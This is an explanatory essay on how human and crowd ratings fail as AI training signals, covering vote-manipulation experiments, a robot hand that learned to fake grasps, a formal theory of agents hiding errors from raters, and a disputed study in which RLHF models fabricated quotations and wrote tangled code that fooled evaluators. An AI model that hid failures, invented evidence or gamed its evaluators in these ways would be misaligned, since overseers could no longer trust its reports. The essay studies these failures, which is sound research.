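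The researchers averaged the ratings of panels with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with each other at 0.62 on average. When participants could see the publisher, the ratings of a panel of eight correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58, which was not significantly lower than 0.62. A panel of 22 reached 0.66, which was significantly higher. Ten ratings cost about 90 cents per article.

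This comparison somewhat favors the lay panel. The researchers compared the panel with the average of three fact-checkers, but compared the fact-checkers with each other one at a time, and an average is less noisy than one person's opinion. A fourth fact-checker who agreed with the other three as well as they agreed with each other would have a correlation of about 0.72 with their average. By that standard, the panel of 22 lay people did slightly worse than one professional, which is still a good result given that they read only a few lines.

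Individual participants often misjudged articles, so averaging their ratings clearly helped, but adding more raters soon stopped making much difference. A panel of 26 who knew the publishers, given one article that most of the fact-checkers called true and one that they did not, rated the true one higher 86% of the time, and larger panels did hardly any better. Disagreement among the fact-checkers explains part of this ceiling, since all three gave the same verdict on only 49% of the articles. But even on the articles where they were unanimous, the figure levelled off at 90–92%. Independent errors should have kept averaging out as the panel grew, so the remaining errors were probably shared across participants.

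Choosing better raters did not remove the limit on how closely a panel agreed with the fact-checkers either. People who knew more about politics, or who did better on a test of reflective thinking, agreed more with the fact-checkers. Using only the higher-scoring half of participants roughly halved the panel size needed to match the fact-checkers' agreement with each other, but it did not significantly improve agreement at 26 raters.

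The experiment is good evidence for using lay panels on ordinary misleading news, but weaker evidence on how they would do against a determined manipulator. Some publishers had presumably written their headlines to deceive, but nobody had tested them on this panel and revised them, and no participant had an obvious reason to collude. Allen and colleagues also could not check how Facebook had selected the articles, although the panel did considerably better on a set of headlines that researchers had chosen.

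### Raters who can see other people's answers

The participants in that experiment worked alone. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) tested what happens when people learn what others think. The researchers put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders the police had recorded in Switzerland in 2006. Each student answered every question five times. Between answers, students saw their group's average, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing new, depending on the question. The researchers paid students for accuracy, not for agreeing with others.

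When students could see other estimates, their answers moved closer together, but the group's combined answer did not become significantly more accurate. The truth also tended to fall nearer the edge of the group's range of estimates, which made that range a worse guide to the truth. The students nevertheless became more confident than those who had worked alone.

An identity that Lorenz and colleagues used helps to explain this:

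squared error of the group's average = average squared error of its members − variance of their estimates

Suppose the right answer is 10 and two people guess 6 and 16. Their average is 11, so its squared error is 1. Their individual squared errors are 16 and 36, which average 26, and the variance of their guesses is 25. After seeing each other's guesses, they move to 9 and 13, which are both closer to the truth. The average of their squared errors falls to 5 and the variance to 4, but the group's average is still 11, with a squared error of 1. An observer may trust them more because they now nearly agree.

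One extreme rater can move a group's mean almost anywhere but can barely move its median, the middle estimate when they are put in order. Lorenz and colleagues removed a few students' absurdly large estimates, which they took to be attempts to see how far one person could push the mean. Even without those estimates, the mean was a poor way to combine answers to these questions, because a few honest guesses were far too high. When students estimated a number of murders, the mean of their first estimates was 838 and the median was 170, while the true number was 198.

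Contact between raters can also help. In *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014) had American students answer 16 questions alone and then discuss each one online for 90 seconds, in groups of eight to ten. Their second estimates were significantly more accurate on 75% of the questions, while students who answered again alone did not improve. The students in the discussion groups could exchange reasons, whereas those in Zurich saw only numbers. The two studies also measured different things. The 75% refers to individuals' errors, which can shrink while the group's combined error stays the same, as in the example above. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of social influence depends on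 how the first estimates are distributed, together with how much influence is concentrated in a few members.

None of these groups had a member who was trying to mislead the rest for gain. An experiment on a news website came closer to this. *Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports the effect of adding a single false vote to randomly chosen new comments, whose scores other readers could see. The study ran for five months and covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. Observatório da Imprensa reports that 4,049 received a false up-vote and 1,942 a false down-vote, while the researchers left the others alone.

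The first person to see a comment with a false up-vote was 32% more likely to vote it up, and these comments finished with scores 25% higher on average. The comments were chosen at random, so differences in their quality are unlikely to explain this. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, adds that the false votes drew more people into voting, but not a noticeably different kind of person. The share of up-votes rose within groups of similar users, so at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinion.

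False down-votes had little lasting effect, because other users corrected them with up-votes. False up-votes spread in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those on economics or IT.

Users of other websites may not correct false down-votes as users of that one did. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on the discussion site Reddit, with 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments. One false up-vote raised the final scores of posts by 11% on average but did not significantly raise those of comments. One false down-vote lowered the scores of posts by 5% and of comments by 37%, and users did not make up the loss. Reddit shows highly rated items more prominently, so a false vote can change how many people see an item as well as what they think of it.

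The collusion threshold assumes that honest raters ignore the colluders. If honest raters can see the running score, an attacker may need far fewer accounts, because one early vote can lead honest raters to vote the same way. A website can prevent this by hiding the score from each person until they have voted. Lorenz and colleagues also concluded that it is valuable to collect people's estimates before they learn what others have said.

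## The robot hand that only seemed to grasp, and the theory of hidden evidence

Keeping raters from seeing each other's votes does not help if they all watch the same misleading video. This problem arose in one of the first experiments in training AI on human choices, which used a robot hand and a single camera.

### A hand between the camera and the object

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early form of RLHF, in which people chose between video clips instead of written answers. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the system begins by acting at random, and from time to time a person watches two clips of its behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal. The person keeps comparing new clips as the system trains, and most of the pairs are ones for which the reward model's predictions are uncertain.

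The method needed little human effort. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which one person made in less than an hour, while the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours. DeepMind (2017) reported that 30 minutes of feedback from a non-expert was sometimes enough. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the systems needed feedback on less than 1% of what they did, so a few mistaken choices could affect the whole of training.

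In one task, the researchers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The evaluators saw a flat image, in which depth is hard to judge. The hand learned to stop between the camera and the object, which made it look as if it was holding the object when it wasn't. The evaluators sometimes mistook this for a real grasp and rewarded it.

The researchers fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which made depth easier to estimate. OpenAI did not report how the researchers noticed the false grasps, how often these fooled the evaluators, or how well the hand grasped after the fix. The case shows that such a failure can happen but gives no error rate to compare with other cases.

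Training strengthened whichever movements the reward model scored highly, so the hand's movements could mislead people without any plan to deceive them. DeepMind (2020) later used the case to illustrate how errors in human feedback can teach a reward model the wrong goal.

The white lines helped because they improved the evidence, but the researchers first had to work out that the evaluators lacked depth cues. Identifying what evaluators are missing is fairly easy with a robot hand, but much harder with an AI agent that runs hundreds of commands on a computer and shows its user a short report.

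### What raters believe they saw

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops a mathematical theory of this kind of failure. It starts from partial observation, meaning that raters see only part of what happened. ChatGPT users, for example, can give a thumbs-up to an answer without seeing the web pages that the model read. The theory covers only evidence that never reaches raters, not evidence they miss because they have too little time, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

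Raters who see part of what happened have to guess the rest. The theory describes the guess as a belief, which gives a probability to everything that could have happened. Let s be everything that happens in one run of a program, and O(s) the part that the rater sees. B(s′ | O(s)) is the probability that the rater then gives to s′ being what really happened. The true return G(s) is the value that the rater would place on the run after seeing all of it. The believed return is the average of the true returns of all the possibilities, weighted by the rater's belief:

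G_obs(s) = sum over all s′ of B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

A policy, written π, is the rule an AI system uses to choose its actions. J(π) is the average true return of the runs that the policy produces, and J_obs(π) is their average believed return.

The theory assumes that raters choose between two runs according to the Bradley–Terry formula from the first section, but with believed returns as the scores. A reward model with unlimited data would therefore learn the believed returns, up to a constant that makes no difference to comparisons. This leads to the main result:

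RLHF favours the policy with the highest J_obs(π), not the one with the highest J(π)

Training on these ratings maximises the return that raters believe they saw. It also maximises the actual return only if the policy that looks best to them is the best.

Suppose that a success is worth 1 and a failure 0. An honest program succeeds 60% of the time and shows its failures, so its true and believed returns are both 0.6. Another program succeeds only 50% of the time, but hides its failures. Raters recognise its successes and give each hidden failure an 80% chance of being a success. Its believed return is

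0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9

Training therefore favours the worse program by a wide margin. The second program scores higher whenever raters give a hidden failure more than a 20% chance of being a success, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 is 0.6. Raters don't have to be especially gullible to do that.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues separate two errors that raters can make about a run. The overestimation error is the amount by which the believed return exceeds the true return, or zero if it does not. The underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short, or zero. Averaged over a policy's runs, these errors account for the whole difference between how good the policy looks and how good it is:

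J_obs(π) − J(π) = average overestimation − average underestimation

A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to another if raters overestimate its return by more and also believe its return is higher. The program that hides failures is an example. Raters overestimate each hidden failure by 0.8, which averages 0.4 across all runs, but they do not overestimate the honest program. The definition does not require intent to deceive, so it also fits the robot hand.

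A policy shows overjustification relative to another policy if its true return is lower but raters underestimate that return by less. It gives up something of value to make a good impression. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser describing last week's work, when fifteen minutes would have left time to discuss what to do next.

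They proved that one or both of these faults must appear whenever training on partial observations goes wrong. If no policy both is truly best and looks best to raters, the one that looks best has a higher believed return and a lower true return than the truly best one. Believed return minus true return is therefore larger for the policy that looks best. By the equation above, raters must overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation. It does not show how large the fault will be, which depends on the task and on what raters believe.

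Making raters more suspicious can replace one fault with the other. Suppose now that a successful run leaves no message, so a blank log could mean either success or a hidden error. Of three programs, the first succeeds 60% of the time, keeps a short log and shows its errors. The second succeeds 50% of the time and hides its errors. The third succeeds 60% of the time and produces a long log that proves it, but the log wastes the user's time, which lowers the value of every run by 0.1.

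| Program | True return | Believed return if raters give a blank log an 80% chance of success | Believed return if they give it a 40% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short log, errors shown | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Errors hidden | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Long log | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Trusting raters give the highest rating to the program that hides its errors, and suspicious raters give it to the one with the long log, so the best program does not get it at any level of trust. The best program leaves a blank log in 60% of its runs, while the program that hides errors leaves one in every run.

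The problem would disappear if raters knew which program had produced each log and how that program behaved. They would treat every blank log from the first program as a success and half of those from the second as failures, so the believed returns would equal the true ones. Lang and colleagues consider such well-informed raters unrealistic. Raters of a system in training would also have to keep track of its changing behaviour.

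*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) also shows why it matters whether users know the assistant's policy. It studies assistants that share their user's goals completely, and proves that even such an assistant may have good reason to limit what the user sees, for example to simplify a decision that the user would otherwise be likely to get wrong. With less information, a user who knows the assistant's policy is less certain but can still give each possibility the right probability. Hiding information therefore doesn't prove that an assistant has bad goals.

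Lang and colleagues also tested the theory on small simulated tasks in which an agent installs software and a simulated rater reads the log. In one task, the agent could keep error messages out of the log. If the log did not mention a package, the rater assigned probabilities to two explanations, that the agent had skipped the package or that it had hidden a failed attempt. When the probability of a hidden failure was low, the agent learned to hide failures. It switched to honest logging at exactly the probability that the theory predicted. In another task, where the agent chose between short and long logs, the predictions were right in all but four of the settings tested. These tests confirm the calculations but provide little evidence about people, because the researchers gave the simulated rater the beliefs that the theory assumes.

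### When misled ratings still reveal the true goal

Ordinary RLHF treats raters as if they had seen everything. If a developer knew what raters could see and what they concluded from it, the developer could sometimes infer from the ratings what the raters really wanted.

In the first example above, raters prefer a visible success to a blank log by 0.2, and they give the blank log a 20% chance of being a failure. A developer who knows about that 20% can divide 0.2 by it to find that raters value a success 1 point more than a failure. With a full record of each run, the developer can then score a hidden failure as 0 instead of 0.8. This lowers the dishonest program's return from 0.9 to 0.5, so the honest program wins even though the raters are still wrong about the blank logs.

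This does not work if raters can never tell two outcomes apart. In the installation task, a successful installation produced the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. Suppose raters consider the two cases equally likely and rate the log at 1. They would give the same rating whether both kinds of success were worth 1, or a success with error messages left on was worth −9 and one with them off was worth 11. An agent trained on the second interpretation would always switch the messages off. More ratings would not show which interpretation is right, because the ratings depend only on the average.

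Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity. In their theorem, a return function fits all the ratings exactly when it has the form

G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ

Here c is a harmless constant. G′ is any change in the returns that leaves the believed return of every possible observation the same (ker B) and can be produced by adding up rewards for the individual states in a run (im Γ). If the only such change is zero, the ratings determine the true goal. Otherwise, some goals that fit the ratings may be unsafe, and training on one of them can be even worse than ordinary RLHF.

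Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had chosen the wrong action. Training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found the best action in three. In one of those three, the theory had predicted that ambiguity would remain, and they attribute the success to luck. In the fourth case, ambiguity remained and the agent kept hiding errors.

The correction also requires a good estimate of what raters believe. Lang and colleagues proved that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a limited error in the inferred goal. That error can still be large, and the same mistake about raters' beliefs causes a larger one when raters are more trusting. If raters give a blank log a 20% chance of failure and the developer assumes 25%, the inferred difference between success and failure is 0.8 instead of 1. If they give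 it 5% and the developer assumes 10%, the inferred difference is only 0.5.

### Modelling features, showing outcomes and checking the record

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes a model in which raters form beliefs about a few features that matter to them, such as whether the hand is holding the ball. This is more realistic than assuming that they assign a probability to every possible sequence of events on a computer. If a developer knows that an evaluator believed the hand was holding the ball, the developer can treat the approval as a reward for holding it, not for hovering in front of it.

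Ambiguity about what raters value can remain in this model even if they see the entire output. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, raters judge computer code by its security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. They rate four pieces and overlook the only security flaw. Their ratings then contain no information about how much they dislike such flaws, so even a goal that rewards security flaws fits the ratings perfectly. Adding a fifth piece, identical to the misjudged one except that the raters notice its flaw, removes the ambiguity. The difference between the two ratings is the value they place on a flaw.

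More generally, the ambiguity disappears if the developer can reconstruct the features of every possible output by adding and subtracting the sets of features that raters believe they saw. Raters can be wrong about some outputs as long as they correctly recognise each important feature in at least one output and the developer knows which features they missed in the others. Lang and Forré suggest that large AI models could supply this knowledge, but they did not test the idea. A developer who relied on such a model would need a way to check that it represented the raters' beliefs correctly.

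Another approach is to give raters better evidence before they judge. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping chatbots in two ways. Ordinary training used ratings given straight after the conversation, while the alternative first showed the rater a simulated outcome, such as whether the product met the customer's needs. An AI model provided the ratings for both. The researchers then recruited 200 people online to shop with one of the chatbots and rate it from 1 to 5, before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirements.

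| | Ordinary training | Training with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit to the shopper | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots' first ratings were almost the same, although one served its customers far better. Liang and colleagues scored an unsuitable purchase as −1, no purchase as 0, and a suitable purchase as up to 1, depending on its price. Users of the ordinary chatbot averaged below 0, so they would have done better on average by buying nothing. In one example from training, it told a customer who needed an 8K screen that two products had 8K screens, when neither did.

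This is good evidence that seeing the outcome can correct a misleading first impression, at least for simple purchases. Whether a television has an 8K screen is easy to check, and the outcome is known soon enough to include in a rating. The consequences of medical advice or a large software project would be much harder to simulate, and the simulation could miss the same problem the rater missed. Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulation, as long as what it tells the customer cannot affect the simulated outcome.

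When an AI agent's actions leave a full record, another person or model can inspect what the rater did not see. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, trained a monitoring model to search such records for deception and penalised the agent when a separate verifier confirmed the monitor's findings. This reduced deception in their tests, even when the monitor was less capable than the agent. Their guarantee that honesty is the agent's better strategy holds only if the verifier's errors are small and the penalty outweighs what the agent gains by deceiving the rater.

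## An experiment on whether training teaches models to mislead evaluators

Raters can also approve a wrong answer when they have all the evidence but too little time to go through it. Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes this more likely. They paid people to judge answers from models before and after training, and compared the verdicts with gold labels. They reported that training made wrong answers more convincing without making the models more accurate. The work appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Later that year, three other researchers reported serious faults in the training code.

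### Two tasks and three kinds of reward

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a set of comprehension questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words. For each question, three to five people without a time limit had determined which of four options was correct. Wen and colleagues kept that option and the most popular wrong one. The model had to choose between the two and argue for its choice.

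The programming problems came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic puzzles. The model had to write a Python solution, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's unit tests. A unit test runs a program on one input and checks the result, and each problem had 34 tests on average.

The experiment used the three quantities from the first section as rewards. Correctness was the true reward, an evaluator's approval was the human reward, and the automatic score was the training reward. In the main experiments, the researchers trained the models only on the training reward. They expected the models to learn ways of sounding right that raised this reward, and expected some of these to convince people too.

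The researchers tried three training rewards, two for reading and one for programming. For reading, a task-specific reward model learned from people's earlier verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and a general one learned from 38,716 preference pairs from Chatbot Arena. For programming, the researchers did not have enough human verdicts to train a reward model, so they wrote a rule that imitated evaluators. Because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, the rule rewarded any program that passed the problem's two simplest unit tests. The rule's verdicts correlated more strongly with evaluators' verdicts (0.59) than the programs' actual correctness did (0.49), and almost as strongly as one evaluator's verdicts did with another's (0.63).

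### Screened evaluators with the passage in front of them

The researchers hired 45 readers through Upwork, a website for freelancers. All were native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. After each reader judged ten arguments as a trial, the researchers dropped those with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued, and kept 35. For programming, they hired 20 evaluators, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering who knew Python. They dropped careless evaluators and those whose verdicts looked like they came from ChatGPT, and kept ten.

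Readers had three minutes per question, with the whole passage on the screen. Most people take about 15 minutes to read 4,000 words, so the readers had to skim or search. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the program on their own inputs.

A reader earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Programmers also had to say how confident they were:

| Programmer's verdict | Pay if right | Pay if wrong |
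|---|---|---|
| 100% confident | $9 | $1 |
| 75% confident | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

The researchers wanted the payment scheme to discourage people from answering "unsure", but it also rewarded them for overstating their confidence. A programmer with no idea whether a program worked could expect to earn an average of $5 by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% confidence and $2 by honestly answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues therefore warn against treating the stated confidence as a probability. They counted an answer as approval only if it gave more than 50% confidence that the output was correct, so "unsure" counted as a rejection.

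These raters had advantages that some lay raters lack. Screening had removed the most credulous, correct verdicts earned more than wrong ones, and everyone could check the model's work. The programmers were nearly experts. A visitor to Chatbot Arena may spend a minute on a vote and earns nothing for getting it right. Raters like that would probably have approved more wrong answers even before the model was trained, though we can't tell whether training would have increased the number more than it did here.

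### Approval rose and accuracy did not

Evaluators judged both versions of each model, before and after RLHF, on the same 250 questions per task. They did not know which version had produced an output, and nobody saw the same question twice. Changes in the table are in percentage points.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
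| Change in correctness | Close to zero | −1.8 | Close to zero |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, readers who judged its answers using the passage and the argument were wrong 58.5% of the time. They would have done better by tossing a coin.

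The first three rows also show which mistakes became more common. If W is the share of all outputs that are wrong but approved, and J the share that are right but rejected, then

approval − correctness = W − J

error rate = W + J

With the general reward, W − J rose by 11.2 points and W + J by 7.4, so W rose by 9.3 points and J fell by 1.9. Out of every 100 answers, readers approved about nine more wrong ones and rejected about two fewer right ones. In programming, if we treat correctness as unchanged, nearly all of the additional errors were wrong programs that evaluators approved. If we again treat correctness as unchanged, the task-specific reward led readers to approve about 11 more wrong answers per 100 and also to reject about five more right ones.

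Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that both versions got wrong, about 100 in each setup. Questions in the reading task had only two options, so both versions must have chosen the same wrong answer, and only their arguments for it differed. Readers approved that answer far more often when they saw the trained model's argument.

Error rates rose for 71% of the readers in the task-specific reward setup, 76% of those in the general reward setup and 90% of the programmers, so a few gullible evaluators could not have produced these results. If training had no effect, increases this large would occur 0.3% of the time in each reading setup and 4.9% of the time in programming, which had only ten evaluators. Evaluators did not try less hard when judging the trained models' work. Readers used their full three minutes for both versions, and programmers spent slightly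 longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

The researchers also trained models directly on the true reward and had people judge 160 of the questions again. This time correctness rose, while approval rose slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than with the imitation rewards. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't make wrong answers persuasive by itself, and its effect depends heavily on the reward.

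### How the wrong answers became convincing

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version did it more convincingly. On a question about redirecting funds to open-access journals, both chose the wrong answer, that publishers would end up with more money. The untrained version gave a loose argument without figures. The trained version produced a long quotation, which Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated, with named researchers, dates and sums such as $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. The evaluator agreed and cited the statistics as a reason. The figures were about national economies and had little to do with publishers' income, but someone with three minutes could easily miss that.

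The trained model was also better at picking real sentences that seemed to support a wrong answer. In a science fiction story about robots called Belphins, it quoted several passages to argue that the Belphins were an alien race. Its arguments were also more consistent than those of the untrained model, which sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which helped readers see that it was wrong. The trained model's errors were subtler than the untrained model's crude mistakes about cause and effect, and readers overlooked them.

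In programming, evaluators relied on running tests. The trained model's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while the untrained model's usually failed the first. In one case, the untrained model put a key step in a separate, clearly named function, where evaluators quickly found the mistake. The trained model wrote tangled nested loops instead. An evaluator who could not follow them resorted to testing, and the program passed all of the evaluator's tests but failed almost three quarters of the official ones. The untrained model's program passed more than twice as many official tests as the trained model's.

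The model cannot make up test results, but people choose tests in predictable ways, and training on the two simplest tests had favoured programs that passed simple tests. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that experienced programmers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. An evaluator who tested unusual or very large inputs would have been harder to fool.

Wen and colleagues also tried an automatic remedy, a probe, which is a small program that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had deliberately trained a model to write flawed code in response to a trigger, and a probe separated its flawed programs from its sound ones almost perfectly. On the programs from the RLHF experiment, an improved version of that probe did little better than guessing. One possible reason is that the model had no internal record of its programs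 being wrong for the probe to detect.

### Faults in the training code

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of the effect might come from mistakes in the training. They had wanted to build on the experiment. When they re-ran the reading task with the general reward, they got the same pattern at first, with the reward rising and accuracy falling slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter for about 98% of the questions, A in some runs and B in others. Even before RLHF, the original team's model had answered B 88.5% of the time.

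The code cut each story off after at most 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the question, and it judged that about 88% did not. GPT-4o can be wrong, but it answered well over 90% of the questions correctly when it had the full stories, so the estimate is probably not far off.

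On questions with two options, the original model was right about 52% of the time before training and 50% after it. It was guessing throughout because in most cases it had no way to find the answer, so training could improve only its argument.

The reward models received even less information. They were given the question, the two options, and the model's answer and argument, but no part of the story. They could distinguish real quotations from invented ones, and right answers from wrong ones, only by how plausible they sounded. An appendix to the paper by Wen and colleagues lists these inputs, but the main text does not discuss the story's omission.

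The code for the programming task had milder faults. It cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that evaluators found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result, but they did not re-run that task.

For the setup they did re-run, they gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. The original model, Llama 2, could not process texts that long, so they switched to the newer Llama 3.1. They also told the model to reason before answering, and told the reward model which quotations actually appeared in the story. To separate the effects of these changes, they did another run with the new model and new instructions, but with the same text missing as before.

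| Model and instructions | Story text | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Cut short, and hidden from the reward model | About 50% |
| New | Cut short, and hidden from the reward model | Close to guessing |
| New | Complete for both | 72% |

The new model with complete stories was right 49% of the time before training and 72% after. This gain is strong evidence that a model will learn to answer correctly if it can find the answer and the reward model can check it.

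The case against the original result has two weaknesses. In their summary, Chandna and colleagues attribute the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy entirely to the missing text. Yet the pattern had already disappeared in the run with the new model and the text still missing, so either the new model or the new instructions must have removed it. They also looked only for accuracy that fell while the reward rose. Wen and colleagues required only that approval rise more than correctness, so a model that kept guessing while its arguments improved would still qualify.

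Nobody repeated the human study with the corrected model, so we don't know how convincing its remaining mistakes are. Suppose they became as convincing as in the original experiment, where the share of wrong answers that readers approved rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. Before training, 51 of every 100 answers were wrong, and readers would have approved about 24 of them. After training, 28 were wrong and readers would have approved about 20, so the gain in accuracy would slightly outweigh the gain in persuasiveness.

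### The original team's reply

Chandna and colleagues' post on LessWrong, a discussion forum, included a reply from the original team. On realism, the team argued that popular training software commonly cuts texts short, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts even if the leading laboratories can. The team had kept the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. Earlier experiments on AI debate had also used judges who could not read the whole story.

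On intent, the team replied that they had used a flawed reward deliberately, to study what happens under flawed supervision. They had never instructed a model to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception, so they regarded the effect on human evaluators as unintended, though they accepted that intention is a matter of degree.

The comparison with earlier debate experiments is not very convincing. Judges in those experiments could not see the whole story, but they had a tool that confirmed whether a quotation was genuine, and in some versions they also heard from an opposing debater. The reward models had no such tool and no opposing debater. They also did not closely resemble the evaluators in this experiment, who had the passage on screen and could at least search it.

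The team's reply that it didn't ask for deception is better, but nobody had accused it of doing so. The objection was that the training was unusual, and unusual training can also mislead people by accident. The paper had said that the effect "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices", and a reader on LessWrong pointed out that later authors had cited it as a natural example rather than a deliberately simplified demonstration.

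### The human errors survive, the claim about standard training does not

The faults in the code affect how the model came to produce misleading arguments, but not how people responded to them. The evaluators judged actual model outputs, and the gold labels used to score their judgments were sound. Careful readers with the source in front of them approved 65% to 70% of the trained model's wrong answers, and better arguments for the same mistakes accounted for much of that. These figures are still good evidence of what lay raters miss in three minutes.

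The reading results show that if a model can't find the right answer and the reward can't be based on correctness, training rewards persuasion, because nothing else raises the score. This fits the theory of hidden evidence in the previous section. The results do not show that standard RLHF makes models more misleading, but a developer could create these conditions without noticing, for example by training a model on questions that are too hard for it. This may become more common as AI systems take on work that their raters cannot check.

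The programming result is in between. Most of the problem descriptions were complete, and the model could raise its reward by writing programs that worked. But the reward was based on two easy tests, and companies would be unlikely to train a coding model on that alone. The experiment had ten evaluators, and its result only just met the usual 5% threshold for significance, so it needs to be repeated with a better reward before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

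Other work gives the general worry some support. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF and found that the share of responses with a perfect rating of 5 rose to more than 80%. On questions about politics, vague qualifiers ("weasel words") became more frequent by about 10%, empty rhetoric by 6%, and both unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with selected truths) by about 4%. All four also increased in a shopping task. These figures measure how often misleading language appeared, not how many people believed it. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on users' ratings.

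### Explanations written to win trust

In the experiments so far, misleading arguments were a by-product of training. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) studies what happens when someone writes them on purpose. In its scenario, an attacker cannot change the AI's answer but can control how the explanation presents it, for instance by tampering with the software between a model and its users.

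The participants were 205 people from an American university and Amazon Mechanical Turk. They saw 40 multiple-choice questions in random order, each with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Ten of the answers were correct and 30 were wrong. A language model wrote all the explanations, following instructions that varied the type of reasoning, evidence, tone and layout. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

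Participants based about 65% of their ratings mainly on the explanation, for right and wrong answers alike. In these ratings, wrong answers averaged 4.53 on a seven-point scale and correct ones 4.59, a difference small enough to be chance. This comparison, which Fan and colleagues emphasise, exaggerates how helpless people were. Participants chose their reason after seeing the answer, and those who recognised a mistake from their own knowledge often gave that as the reason, which took their ratings out of the comparison. When people relied on what they already knew, wrong answers averaged 4.47 and correct ones 5.76. Across all ratings, correct answers scored 0.37 points higher than wrong ones, so participants could tell them apart, but only weakly.

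The averages also hide large differences between questions:

| | Average trust in wrong answers | Average trust in correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Hard questions | 4.73 | 4.53 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
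| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |

On hard questions, and in medicine and business, people trusted the wrong answers more than the correct ones. Training a model on these ratings would have pushed it towards wrong answers in the subjects where users most need help. The finding fits Mercier's view that people judge a message by what they already know. Most adults know some history and can follow a simple argument, but few can tell whether a claim about physiology is plausible.

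Explanations with citations or statistics earned more trust than those without in nearly every subject, and a neutral tone did better than flattery or displays of sympathy in most subjects. The most successful combination was a step-by-step argument with citations, a neutral tone and visual formatting. With that combination, wrong answers scored 0.91 points higher than correct ones. The exact ranking is unreliable because fewer than 6,000 ratings of wrong answers were divided among more than a hundred combinations, but the advantage of citations rests on far more ratings.

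People with a bachelor's or master's degree rated wrong answers almost 0.6 points lower than correct ones, while people without a degree rated them only about 0.2 to 0.3 points lower. Participants aged 18 to 24 barely distinguished between wrong and correct answers. The largest gap, more than a point, was among people over 65, but there were only five of them.

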